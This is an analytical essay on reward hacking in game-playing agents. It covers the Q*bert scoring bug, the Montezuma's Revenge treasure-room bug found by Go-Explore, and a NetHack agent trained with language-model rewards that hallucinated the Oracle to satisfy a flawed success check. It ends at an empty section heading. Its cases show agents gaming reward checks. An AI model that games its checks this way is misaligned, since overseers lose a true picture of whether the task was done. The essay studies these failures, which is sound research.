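The score of 572,510 comes from a single training run. After every million frames of training, Dabney and colleagues froze the network, let it play for 500,000 frames, and recorded its average score. They reported the best average so far, which after 200 million frames is the best of about 200 tests. This method favours lucky moments within a run, because a high-scoring trick that the network used briefly and then lost would still raise the reported score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues instead tested their networks as they stood at set times, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

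Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), including several members of the original team, later reran QR-DQN-1 with the same game settings in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. It scored 17,573.5 on Q\*bert. The table below compares this score with the original results and includes four other games on which the two loss functions gave very different scores.

| Game | QR-DQN-0 | QR-DQN-1 | QR-DQN-1, rerun |
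|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 26,646 | 572,510 | 17,573.5 |
| Berzerk | 34,798 | 3,117 | 2,151.2 |
| Phoenix | 65,767 | 16,585 | 15,475.2 |
| Asterix | 454,461 | 261,025 | 306,055.9 |
| James Bond | 1,028 | 4,703 | 5,298.5 |

Each version scores far higher than the other on some games, so a large difference on one game is weak evidence about the loss function. In the rerun, the Q\*bert score fell by a factor of 33, while no other positive score among the 57 games fell by as much as a factor of three. If the smoother loss reliably led to high Q\*bert scores, the rerun should have produced one too.

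Rowland and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds. None of the three runs can have come close to the original score of 572,510, because one run at that score would have raised the average to at least 190,000 even if the other two had scored zero. They also trained two related learners on the same network design, with three seeds each, and these scored 14,536 and 17,418.

Counting both the original run and the rerun, QR-DQN-1 reached a very high score in one run out of four. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 1% to 81%, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for the canonical evolution strategy. One in four may also be an overestimate, since the original run attracts attention only because its score was so high.

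Researchers usually rescale each score so that random play counts as 0% and the human tester as 100%. On this scale, QR-DQN-1 scored 4,306% on Q\*bert and had a mean of 915% over all 57 games, against 881% for QR-DQN-0. Without Q\*bert, the means would be about 854% and 893%, putting QR-DQN-0 ahead. QR-DQN-1, which uses the smoother loss, thus had the higher mean because of one probably lucky run, but it also had the higher median, which a single extreme score hardly affects.

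When averaged over three seeds, QR-DQN-1's mean was 864%, or 51 points lower. If one seed had scored 572,510 on Q\*bert and the other two about 20,000 each, the mean would have fallen by about 49 points. That is close to the actual drop, but changes in other games could also have caused it.

### How QR-DQN-1 may have earned its points

The average of 572,510 is at least compatible with the scoring bug. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that most recent work stopped each game after 30 minutes. If Dabney and colleagues used that limit, QR-DQN-1 earned at least 318 points per second on average. The evolved agent's bug yields about 40 points per decision, or 600 per second. A test of 500,000 frames fits only four or five full-length games, so a few games with the bug and a few without it could easily produce that average.

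Skilled play without the bug might also produce such a score. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,400,000 for Q\*bert, taken from the record-keeping site Twin Galaxies. They also write that human records on Atari games in general took several hours of play. A player scoring at QR-DQN-1's estimated rate would reach 2,400,000 in a little over two hours. If the Q\*bert record also took several hours, the agent would have scored faster than the record holder. However, the record total doesn't show whether the player used an exploit.

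QR-DQN-1 could also have been luring Coily off the pyramid. This exploit may fit the agent's training better than the scoring bug, because it may not require losing a life. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, DQN and several of its successors ended a training episode as soon as the agent lost a life. Dabney and colleagues followed DQN's training procedure, so their agent probably had no chance to learn the evolved agent's route to the scoring bug, which involves deliberately losing three lives.

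There is good evidence that gradient-based learners can settle into exploits of this general kind. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements, and a variant of their own. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the agent changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

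Reward clipping encourages this behaviour by favouring many small rewards over a single large one. In Bowling, agents learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

### A planner with no trained network

Fractal Monte Carlo, the planning method that Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester describe in *Fractal AI*, scored 999,975 on Q\*bert without training a network. It chooses each move by trying out possible futures in a copy of the game. It learns nothing from one game to the next, so its score does not depend on the capacity of a learned policy.

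Hernandez Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis (2018), in *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy*, set out the procedure. The planner makes many copies of the current game, called walkers, and each walker takes a random action. It then gives walker i the value

VRᵢ = Rᵢ · Dᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the walker's reward and Dᵢ is the distance between its observation and that of another walker picked at random, both rescaled to make them comparable. A walker that has died, or that has a low value compared with another, may jump to the other walker's position. The walkers repeat these steps until the planner runs out of time or simulated moves. The planner then chooses the first action that led to the most surviving walkers.

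The jumps let this search go much deeper than blind search. When one walker reaches a promising state, others join it and continue from there, so the planner does not have to repeat the whole sequence by luck. The distance term works like an intrinsic reward because it favours walkers in unusual states.

The number of simulated moves seems to matter a lot. With 300 per decision, the planner scored 17,950 on Q\*bert when it compared screen images and 22,500 when it compared the contents of the console's memory. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues report a score of 999,999 with an average of 3,691 simulated moves per decision. However, they chose the settings for each game by experiment and intuition, so the number of moves may not be the only difference.

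UCT, a standard method of tree search, scored only 18,850 with 3,000,000 simulated moves per decision, so how a planner distributes its moves evidently matters as well as how many it makes. Fractal Monte Carlo used far fewer, 3,691 per decision, but at that rate a game of 25,000 decisions would still take about 92 million simulated moves. By comparison, the learner QR-DQN-1 made about 50 million decisions in its entire training, assuming the usual four frames per decision.

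The reported score of 999,999 is probably a ceiling rather than an exact result, because every Q\*bert score from a single game in these studies is a multiple of 25, and 999,999 is not. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester classify Q\*bert as "solved due to the 1M bug", by which they mean a limit on the score that the software reports, not the blinking pyramid.

The planner may never have used the scoring bug. It can detect most fatal mistakes in advance, and a player who never dies can reach a million points by clearing one pyramid after another. Unlike QR-DQN-1 and the evolution strategy, it can also test a move in an exact copy of the game before making it. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester themselves call comparisons with learning methods "apples-to-bananas".

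The planner has two versions. The one described above starts a new search before each move. The other searches once from the start of the game until a path reaches a target score, then replays that path. The path only has to work once, whereas a trained policy has to work from different starts, which the evolved network mostly failed to do.

### What a replay would show

A recording of QR-DQN-1's high-scoring games would quickly show how the agent earned its points. The cubes would blink if it used the scoring bug, Coily would repeatedly go over the edge if it was luring him, and the agent would move through one new pyramid after another if it was playing normally.

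A complete list of the agent's actions, including the idle ones at the start, would be enough to recreate the game without a video. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the standard Atari emulator is fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting state always produce the same game. Even a record of when each reward arrived would help show how the agent scored, because the bug gives points almost continuously, luring Coily gives a fixed number at intervals, and ordinary play brings a bonus at the end of each round. The same checks would work for Fractal Monte Carlo.

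The saved network would be more informative than a single game, because researchers could run it from many starting positions and count how often the behaviour occurs. They could also turn on "sticky actions", the random repeats of the previous action that Laidlaw and colleagues used. These should disrupt a trick that depends on a split-second pause more than they disrupt robust ordinary play.

If the network no longer exists, researchers would have to train new ones and watch any that reach an unusually high score. If one in four runs succeeded, ten runs would have a 94% chance of producing at least one such score. If one in twenty succeeded, researchers would need about 59 runs for a 95% chance.

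## Unknown game behaviour and emulator bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

QR-DQN-1, the gradient-based learner that averaged more than half a million points on Q\*bert, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In this Atari game, an explorer moves through three levels of 24 rooms each, collecting keys, diamonds and other items while avoiding enemies and traps. The first reward is the key in the opening room. Random play gets this key about once in half a million steps, so 200 million frames, at four frames per step, would yield about a hundred keys. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, which acts at random in only a small share of its decisions, scored 0 after that many frames.

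After picking up the key, the player must take it back across the room to open one of two doors. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that finishing the first level takes three of its four keys and a route through at least 15 rooms. Intrinsic rewards for novelty help an agent get further. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with such a bonus had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent without it had seen two. An agent that never gets past the first two rooms cannot find a bug in a later one, however many points the bug is worth.

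### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen got around the exploration problem by using a recording of a game they had played themselves. They were novices and used a tool that let them run the game backwards and correct their mistakes. Their recorded game scored 71,500, less than a tenth of what expert players report without such help. Because an emulator can save and restore the complete state of a game, a training episode could start at any moment in the recording.

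The method works as follows:

1. Training starts near the end of the recording. Many copies of the game, called workers, begin at that point or slightly earlier and play on.
2. PPO, the standard gradient-based method, adjusts the network using the rewards from these episodes.
3. The program counts how many episodes earned at least as many points as the human did from the same place. When the share reaches 20%, it moves the starting point back a little.
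4. The process repeats until the starting point reaches the beginning of the game. The agent can then play the whole game without the recording.

In the opening room, for example, the agent first starts in front of the key and needs only one jump to get it. Once it can do that, it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it can already reach the key from the previous starting point, so it only has to discover the short sequence of actions that leads there.

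The saving is easiest to calculate for the N steps of the blind cliff walk. Suppose the agent needs c episodes to learn one new action. When it starts k steps from the end, each episode lasts at most k steps, so the total is at most

c(1 + 2 + … + N) = cN(N + 1)/2.

The total number of steps grows with the square of N, not exponentially. For N = 40, it is 820c. Even if the agent needs a thousand episodes per action, that is 820,000 steps, compared with about 1.1 trillion attempts for blind search. Salimans and Chen's original post described the scaling as linear in N, which is true of the number of actions to learn but not of the total steps, because the episodes get longer as the starting point moves back.

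The method still needed a great deal of search on Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen used 1,024 workers and about 50 billion frames, which is more than 26 years of continuous play and 250 times as many frames as QR-DQN-1 used. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, while the demonstrator scored 71,500 in about 15.

### The reappearing key

Most of the agent's game resembles the demonstration, and Salimans and Chen attribute its higher score to extra diamonds it picked up. But a little under nine minutes into the game, judging by the double-speed video, the agent uses a key that has reappeared, which lets it continue by a different route from the demonstrator's. Salimans and Chen had not known that this could happen.

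Salimans and Chen described the reappearing key in two ways. The notes to the published code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), say the agent exploited "a flaw in the emulator". In their later paper, Salimans and Chen call the reappearance a feature of the game that was unknown to them, and write that it happens once enough time has passed. If the game's designers meant keys to return, using one is ordinary play and not an exploit. A test on a real console settled the same question for the Q\*bert bug, but Salimans and Chen describe no such test.

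*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in what it calls the middle room. Carrying the respawning key there gives a reward that the game should not give. Because the key comes back, an agent can collect this reward endlessly, but the loop traps it in the level. Salimans and Chen's agent scored only 3,000 points more than the demonstrator, so it probably never found this loop.

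The reappearing key is further evidence that finding unknown behaviour doesn't require gradient-free search. PPO is a gradient-based method, and the demonstration brought the agent close enough to the key for random exploration to reach it. The agent could leave the recorded route because Salimans and Chen rewarded it for points, not for copying the human. Training it only to imitate would not have rewarded picking up a key that the human had ignored.

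Capacity may also have mattered, because Salimans and Chen needed an unusually large network. Using a key takes little capacity, but training runs backwards through the game, so the agent had to match the demonstrator on everything after the key's reappearance before its episodes could start any earlier. If the network had been too small to do this, training would have stalled before the agent could find the key. Salimans and Chen do not report whether a smaller network found it, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured.

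It is also unclear how often the method would find the key. OpenAI acknowledges that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed and that the successful one had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through. Each run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent the results were. The finished policy's average score fell to 10,000 when the emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so it probably seldom reached the key under those conditions.

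### Searching without a demonstration

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) at Uber AI Labs explored the game without a human recording. They attributed the failure of earlier methods to two problems. First, an agent forgets how to reach places it has not finished exploring. Intrinsic rewards make this worse, because the bonus for a route is used up once the agent has travelled it, leaving no incentive to return. Second, random exploratory moves can stop the agent from getting back to those places. An agent that makes a random move one time in a hundred has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 decisions without one, and in this game one wrong jump can be fatal.

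Go-Explore keeps an archive of the distinct situations, or "cells", it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats screens that look identical at this size as the same cell. It repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited, and returns there by restoring the saved state of the emulator. Each time, it then takes up to 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time, and adds any new cells to the archive along with the actions that led to them. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.

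The archive serves the same purpose as rewards along the way. Suppose the route to the end of a level has ten stretches, and a burst of random actions has one chance in a thousand of completing each. Blind search from the beginning would need about 10^30 attempts. A search that saves its position after every stretch needs about ten thousand bursts if it always continues from the furthest point. Go-Explore needs more because it has no way to identify the cells on the right route and also explores from many others, but the bursts needed for each stretch still add up rather than multiply.

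After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs had finished the first level. This search uses no neural network, so policy capacity cannot explain its success. Memory between moves evidently matters a lot. Ecoffet and colleagues note that Fractal Monte Carlo, the planner that scored nearly a million on Q\*bert, reached only 5,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. They attribute this partly to the planner starting afresh before every move, which lets it circle among the same few places.

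The search produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as anything in the game changes. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, using Go-Explore's own best games in place of the human recording. They added random idle actions at the start of each game and random repeats of the agent's previous action, so the network had to cope with variation. Only 40% of attempts with a single demonstration succeeded, while all five attempts with ten demonstrations from different searches did.

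They also ran a version whose cells recorded game-specific information: the explorer's position, the room, the level, the keys it held, and the rooms those keys came from. The search used this information, but the final network saw only the screen. The same team improved the method in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) and added a variant that doesn't restore saved states. The table gives the trained networks' mean scores.

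| Version of Go-Explore | Without game-specific information | With game-specific information |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, restoring saved states | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| 2021, restoring saved states | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| 2021, returning by policy | not tested | 97,728 |

The best earlier result under the same test conditions was 11,618, and the human world record was about 1.2 million. The average of 1,731,645 came from games limited to 400,000 frames each. Without the limit, one agent frequently scored over 40 million in about 58 hours of play.

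### The treasure room curse

The last room of each level is a treasure room, where the player has a short time to collect gems worth 1,000 points each before moving on. Go-Explore found a way to stay there indefinitely while new gems kept appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring sequence of actions used this bug.

Players already knew about it. Atari Compendium's *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE* calls it the treasure room "curse" and credits Enrique Rodriguez with the description. To trigger it, the player enters the room and keeps pushing against the right side until the music stops. The explorer then doesn't fall through the floor, so the player can collect treasure until the score rolls over at a million but can never leave the room.

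This is an exploit in the full sense, and Go-Explore found it far more consistently than the evolution strategy found the Q\*bert bug. Among runs that could finish the level, the success rate was 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. The hard part was reaching the room, because the trick described by Atari Compendium mainly requires holding one direction once there. This suits Go-Explore's random exploration, which repeats the previous action 95% of the time and so has better than a one-in-three chance of holding the same action for twenty decisions in a row. A search that picks at random among 18 actions at every decision has a 1 in 18^20 chance of holding a given direction that long.

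To keep the bug from inflating their scores, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every sequence that ended on a lower level than the highest in the archive, since the bug prevents the agent from leaving the level. The version with game-specific information needed no such filter. It gave priority to cells on the highest level reached so far, and none of its highest-scoring sequences used the bug. Changing which cells the search explored next was thus enough to steer it away from an exploit worth many points.

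### Two bugs that held the agent back

Go-Explore also encountered two bugs that lowered its score. Both are in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software that connects learning programs to the Atari emulator.

The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over at one million, which the software wrongly recorded as a reward of about minus one million (Ecoffet et al., 2021). An agent with 999,000 points that picked up a gem would therefore receive a huge penalty, and training would teach it to avoid such successes. No earlier agent had scored enough to trigger this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the software, which allowed their agents to learn to score beyond a million.

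A similar rollover may limit scores in other games. In six of them, including Q\*bert, Go-Explore's search phase ended within 500 points of a million. Its Q\*bert score averaged 999,975 over five runs. Fractal Monte Carlo got the same score, so all five runs presumably stopped at the same limit.

The other bug prevents the agent from advancing to the next level when it is on its last life. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, this doesn't happen in the original game. The bug particularly affected the variant that returns by policy, because that agent had learned to sacrifice lives. Dying costs no points and puts the explorer back where it entered the room, which can be quicker than walking or get it past a hazard. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues had called losing a life in this game a strict waste of time, but two years later their agent was using it as a shortcut. The evolved Q\*bert agent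 similarly threw away lives before it triggered the scoring bug.

The shortcut often left the agent with no spare lives in the treasure room, where the bug stopped its progress. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this by ending each episode at the first death, which also removed the reason to sacrifice lives.

Both bugs lower the measured reward, so neither is an exploit. An agent that seeks only points will encounter them only if it reaches a million points in one case and the end of a level in the other. A search deep enough to find exploits will also find ordinary bugs, which is why Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using such methods to debug games and simulators.

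### The objection to restoring saved states

On the day in November 2018 when Uber announced Go-Explore, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan objected on his blog that restoring saved states is a very strong assumption, since a robot that has dropped a cup cannot reload the moment before. He also doubted that a solution found in a perfectly repeatable simulator could always be made robust later. For example, an archer might have a choice between a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, a search will settle on the tiny bullseye, because one exact shot hits it every time. Making that shot reliable in strong wind during later training may be impossible, so the wide bullseye would have been the better target.

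Exploits that depend on exact timing can be hard to repeat. The evolved Q\*bert network, for example, failed to trigger the scoring bug in most of its test games. A search that restores saved states can find many such tricks that work once and then hardly ever again. For someone looking for bugs, one success is enough, because the recorded actions will reproduce it in the same emulator. But one success is much weaker evidence that a trained agent would come to rely on the trick.

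Irpan made the narrower complaint that the announced scores came from games whose only randomness was the idle actions at the start, while the rival results came from a harder test in which the emulator also repeated actions at random. The 2019 paper corrected this by using both kinds of randomness. Its score with game-specific information was 666,474, compared with the 2,000,000 that Irpan gives for the announcement, but the change of test may not explain the whole difference.

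Ecoffet and colleagues replied to the main objection by saying that some problems require an agent to cope with randomness only when it is finally put to use. Most robot learning already takes place in simulators, which can save and restore their state. They accepted that other problems also involve randomness during training, and that their first method did not address those. They gave an example similar to Irpan's, in which a robot learns to dash through traffic on a busy highway because one lucky sequence of moves works, and never learns to take the bridge.

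Their 2021 variant trains a network with PPO to travel to a chosen cell, instead of restoring a saved state during its search. The network follows the best known route one cell at a time, with a reward of 1 for reaching each intermediate cell and 3 for the last. If the agent gets stuck, its actions gradually become more random. After arriving, it explores with random actions half the time and otherwise by directing the network towards further cells. A route that works only by luck is unlikely to survive, because the agent has to repeat it under changing conditions.

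This variant's score of 97,728 shows that the method can get deep into the game without restoring states. The score is about an eighteenth of the one with restored states, though it was still rising when training ended. The variant also relied on game-specific information, so it addresses only part of Irpan's criticism. Directing the network towards further cells discovered about as many new cells as random actions did at the start of training, and about four times as many by the end. So exploration and learning are not fully separate here, because a network that has learned to climb ladders and avoid skulls can reach places that random actions rarely do.

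Researchers still disagree about restoring states. Mhammedi and Cohan defend it as a training tool that the finished agent doesn't need. Their search runs a group of game copies with random actions and moves any copy that dies to the position of the most successful survivor, judged first by points and then by how unfamiliar the screen is. A search that ranks positions by points first will favour a loop like the one in the middle room. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, instead learns from one continuous stream of play without returning to saved states. It explores by learning skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room, and choosing each as a single action. On ten difficult Atari games, they report the best results so far among agents trained on a single stream, with some of the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge.

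## The hallucination exploit in NetHack

Every game of Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms, so a search can save a route and return to it. NetHack, a dungeon game displayed in text symbols, builds a new dungeon for each game, so a player almost never meets the same situation twice. A gradient-based learner still found an exploit there that takes thousands of turns to set up. The agent's task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Instead, it stayed near the start, ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle.

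### A task with almost no reward

A NetHack player guides a hero through more than 50 levels of monsters, traps and hidden doors. To win, the hero must fetch an amulet from the bottom and escape with it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connects the game to learning programs and defines several smaller tasks, including finding the Oracle. She never moves (NetHack Wiki, *Oracle (monster)*), and she always lives somewhere from the fifth to the ninth level (NetHack Wiki, *Oracle (level)*). To reach her, an agent has to find the stairs on each level, survive the monsters on the way, and choose the right branch of the dungeon.

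Küttler and colleagues trained a standard gradient-based learner for a billion steps on this task, using four kinds of hero. They also tried adding RND, an intrinsic reward for unfamiliar situations. The agents found the Oracle in only one episode, by luck.

The same learner went deep enough on other tasks. When Küttler and colleagues trained it on the game's own score, agents playing the monk, one kind of hero, reached level 5.4 on average. The score rises with every kill, piece of gold and new level, so the agent can start learning right away. In the Oracle task, an agent that never reaches her gets only a penalty of 0.001 for each action that doesn't advance the game clock. Capacity is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because a larger network raised the game score but didn't help agents find even the first staircase.

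### How Motif rewards progress

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to supply rewards along the way. The language model never plays the game. It only compares the short messages that NetHack shows on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "You find a hidden door." The method has four stages:

1. An ordinary learner trains on the game score for a billion steps, in ten separate runs. The researchers save 100 episodes from each run at every 100 million steps and draw 500,000 pairs of screens from them.
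2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the two messages in each pair and picks the one that shows more progress, or neither. The prompt asks it to favour a high score, for instance from killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.
3. A small network learns to give each message a number, r, that agrees with these choices.
4. A new agent plays NetHack, and PPO, the gradient-based method that Salimans and Chen used on Montezuma's Revenge, trains it on these numbers. The agent can receive them alone or together with the task reward.

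The third stage treats the numbers as predictions of what the language model will choose. The probability that it prefers message a to message b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The probability is 73% if r(a) is one higher than r(b), and 95% if it is three higher. Training adjusts the numbers to make the choices Llama 2 made as probable as possible.

Klissarov and colleagues then set the reward to zero for messages in the lower half of the ranking. For the rest, the agent receives

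r_int = r / N³,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode so far. The second appearance is therefore worth an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. However often the agent repeats one message, its total reward for it stays below about 1.2 times the first payment, so it can't profit much from a loop like the regrowing coins in the corridor game. Without this discount, agents playing for score got stuck trying to use armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use.

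Surprisingly, agents trained only on the intrinsic reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, while the score-trained agents rushed downstairs before they were strong enough.

### How the agent dreamed up the Oracle

Motif also succeeded on the Oracle task when the agent received both rewards. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives 40%, citing a 2024 version of Klissarov and colleagues' paper. Klissarov and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, so their success rate doesn't show how many runs learned the trick.

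The agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse. A hallucinating hero sees every monster as some other creature, and the creature keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stood next to it without attacking until it looked like the Oracle. The success check uses only the symbol that appears next to the hero, so it counted the task as complete and gave the reward of 50.

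Standing next to a monster is normally dangerous, but pressing Enter changes the hallucinated creatures without advancing the game clock, so the monster gets no turn to attack. Each press incurs the 0.001 penalty. If the 580 monster types that Küttler and colleagues count are equally likely, the Oracle appears about once in 580 presses. The penalties then total about 0.6 points on average, and the reward is 50 points.

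All of these actions are legal in NetHack. The flaw is in the success check, which is part of the environment code that researchers added to the game. Küttler and colleagues had warned that agents might discover the well-documented exploits in older versions of NetHack, and they built their environment on the latest version.

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce an exploit when added together. The agent trained only on the task reward never learned the exploit. An agent with only the intrinsic reward has no particular reason to look for the Oracle, whether real or hallucinated.

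### Reaching the real Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues reran the task with a stricter check that excluded sightings made while the hero was hallucinating. The Motif agent still found the Oracle when trained with both rewards, though less often than before. With the intrinsic reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods. Motif therefore improved the agent's play in ways that also helped with the intended task.

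Rewording the prompt had an even more striking effect. The new version asked Llama 2 for much the same comparison, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and told the model to comment on uncertainty. Under the original check, the agent trained on the resulting rewards went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the change in behaviour to the wording, although chance differences between runs may also have contributed.

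The agent had the same network and training method under both prompts, and it could reach both solutions. A stronger search could evidently find more than the hallucination route. The route the agent settled on depended on small differences in the rewards along the way, and perhaps on luck.

*MaestroMotif* (2024), a later project by several of the same researchers, replaced the Oracle task with the goal of reaching Delphi, the level where she lives. The paper's stated reason is that a player must pass through Delphi to win but doesn't have to speak to the Oracle. The new goal should also be harder to fake, because hallucination changes how monsters look but not which level the hero is on.

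### Was it deeper exploration?

Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found the exploit. They report that Motif's creators speculated that the intrinsic reward made the search more powerful and let it explore more deeply, exposing the agent to rarer game mechanics. Dharna and colleagues take the case as a reminder that more capable searches may uncover exploits that weaker ones missed.

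The experiments support part of this account. Motif succeeded on the Oracle task, where other methods made no meaningful progress, and the researchers observed how it did so. But the published comparisons don't include how often each kind of agent met a yellow mold, ate one or hallucinated, so it is unclear whether the other agents never encountered the mechanic or encountered it and failed to use it.

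There is some evidence that ordinary learners hallucinated too. Klissarov and colleagues list the messages that received the lowest rewards, and one is "Everything looks SO boring now," which NetHack prints when a hallucination wears off. The messages came from agents trained on game score without help from a language model, so at least one of those agents had hallucinated. It would have received no reward for seeing a false Oracle, because it was playing for score.

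The final stage of the exploit also needs little exploration depth. If a hallucinating hero spends 100 screens next to a monster, with a 1 in 580 chance of seeing the Oracle on each screen, the probability of seeing it at least once is about 16%. An agent that regularly hallucinates and stays near monsters without killing them should therefore soon receive the reward by accident.

The exploit takes thousands of turns because the agent has to stay alive until a yellow mold appears. Most of that time is ordinary play, which Motif rewards. The messages with the highest rewards include "You kill the newt!" and several similar ones, along with two in which the game offers the hero a monster's corpse to eat (a sewer rat in one, a rothe in the other). The intrinsic reward thus encouraged the agent to kill monsters and consider eating them, which are two steps of the exploit, although the prompt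 had mentioned neither food nor hallucination.

The discount for repeated messages may have helped as well. While the hero hallucinates, NetHack puts random monster names into its messages, so a routine fight can produce messages that the agent has not yet seen in that episode, which would earn the full reward. If this effect is large enough, hallucinating would raise the agent's total reward even before the agent had seen a false Oracle. This is untested, however. The intrinsic reward also works against the last step by encouraging the agent to attack the monster next to it.

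Survival skill could explain much of the difference between the methods. An agent that lives longer meets more monsters, including more yellow molds. In Küttler and colleagues' experiments, the longest-lived agents survived for 1,713 steps on average while training on a task that rewarded eating. An agent that gets no reward isn't trained to fight or eat, so it would often die before the exploit became possible.

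### What the language model contributed

The language model affects only the rewards, and the policy is a separate, much smaller network. With Llama 2 as the judge, the 70-billion-parameter version led to much more consistent success on the Oracle task than the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions, but this doesn't show that a policy with more capacity finds the exploit more easily.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 models and found no significant difference between the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Size probably mattered in the earlier experiment because the smaller Llama 2 models were worse at judging the messages, a weakness the newer small model evidently did not share. Knowledge of the game certainly varies between models. When Klissarov and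 colleagues asked FLAN-T5 XXL about NetHack, it described the game as a first-person shooter.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no language model. It represents each word in a message as a list of numbers, learned beforehand from ordinary text, and adds the lists together. It does the same for a written goal, and the reward is the similarity between the two sums, divided by N³. The goal was the sentence from Motif's prompt about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. This reward ignores word order and captures meaning only crudely. A goal asking for gold without combat and one asking for combat without gold produced nearly identical agents. Yet the reward matched Motif or came close to it on the Oracle task and the others.

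The table compares the intrinsic rewards that the two groups added to the task reward.

| Intrinsic reward | Tested by | Result on the Oracle task |
|---|---|---|
| None | both groups | No meaningful progress |
| Bonuses for novelty (RND, E3B and NovelD) | Klissarov and colleagues | No meaningful progress |
| The same value for every message | Klissarov and colleagues | No meaningful progress |
| Preferences of Llama 2 (70 billion) | Klissarov and colleagues | About 30% success |
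| Similarity to the written goal, with the discount for repeats | Zheng and colleagues | Close to Motif |
| Similarity to the written goal, without the discount | Zheng and colleagues | Zero success |

Rewarding every message equally was not enough. The agent needed the discount and some indication of which events were worth pursuing, though that indication could be very rough. A single sentence from a person, together with general knowledge of which words are related, provided most of the guidance that Motif had obtained from a language model with 70 billion parameters.

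This is still prior knowledge, but much less of it. Zheng and colleagues used the original success check, which also accepts a hallucinated Oracle. They knew that agents could cheat on the task but kept it because it is still difficult. Their success rates therefore show that agents can solve the task with several different rewards, but not that each reward leads to the exploit. Their agents also had shortcuts for eating and for drinking potions, so the two groups' results are not strictly comparable.

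Search budget is another possible explanation, because Motif's data came from an extra billion steps of play by agents that had access to the game score. Zheng and colleagues tested this indirectly with ONI, a system that queries the language model about messages while the agent is training and needs no data collected beforehand. Its best version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well, so an agent can succeed without the extra data, though the data may have helped.

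The most likely explanation is that Motif's rewards taught the agent to stay alive and kill monsters, which gave it many more chances to encounter a yellow mold. The language model was a convenient source of those rewards, and may also have helped by encouraging the agent to eat corpses. There is little evidence that Motif found the exploit by trying longer sequences of unrewarded actions than other methods did.

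### Experiments that could settle it

Neither study includes the obvious comparison with an agent that trains on the game score and the Oracle reward together, with no language model. The score rewards kills and new levels, and it can also keep agents near the start, where the exploit takes place. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. If an agent like that also learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the language model's knowledge would be unnecessary.

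Another experiment would start an ordinary learner's episodes beside a dead yellow mold, much as Salimans and Chen started episodes just before the key. If the learner soon discovered the trick, the main obstacle would be surviving long enough to meet and kill the mold. If it still failed, the difficulty would be eating the corpse or leaving the next monster alone.

The effect of rewarding the agent for eating corpses is also easy to test. Researchers could set the reward for every message about eating to zero and train Motif again. If the new agent lived as long as the old one but rarely hallucinated, the language model's specific preferences mattered as well as the survival skills they encouraged. An easier first step would be to count the yellow molds that each kind of agent meets, kills and eats per episode.

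## Physics exploits in simulated hide-and-seek

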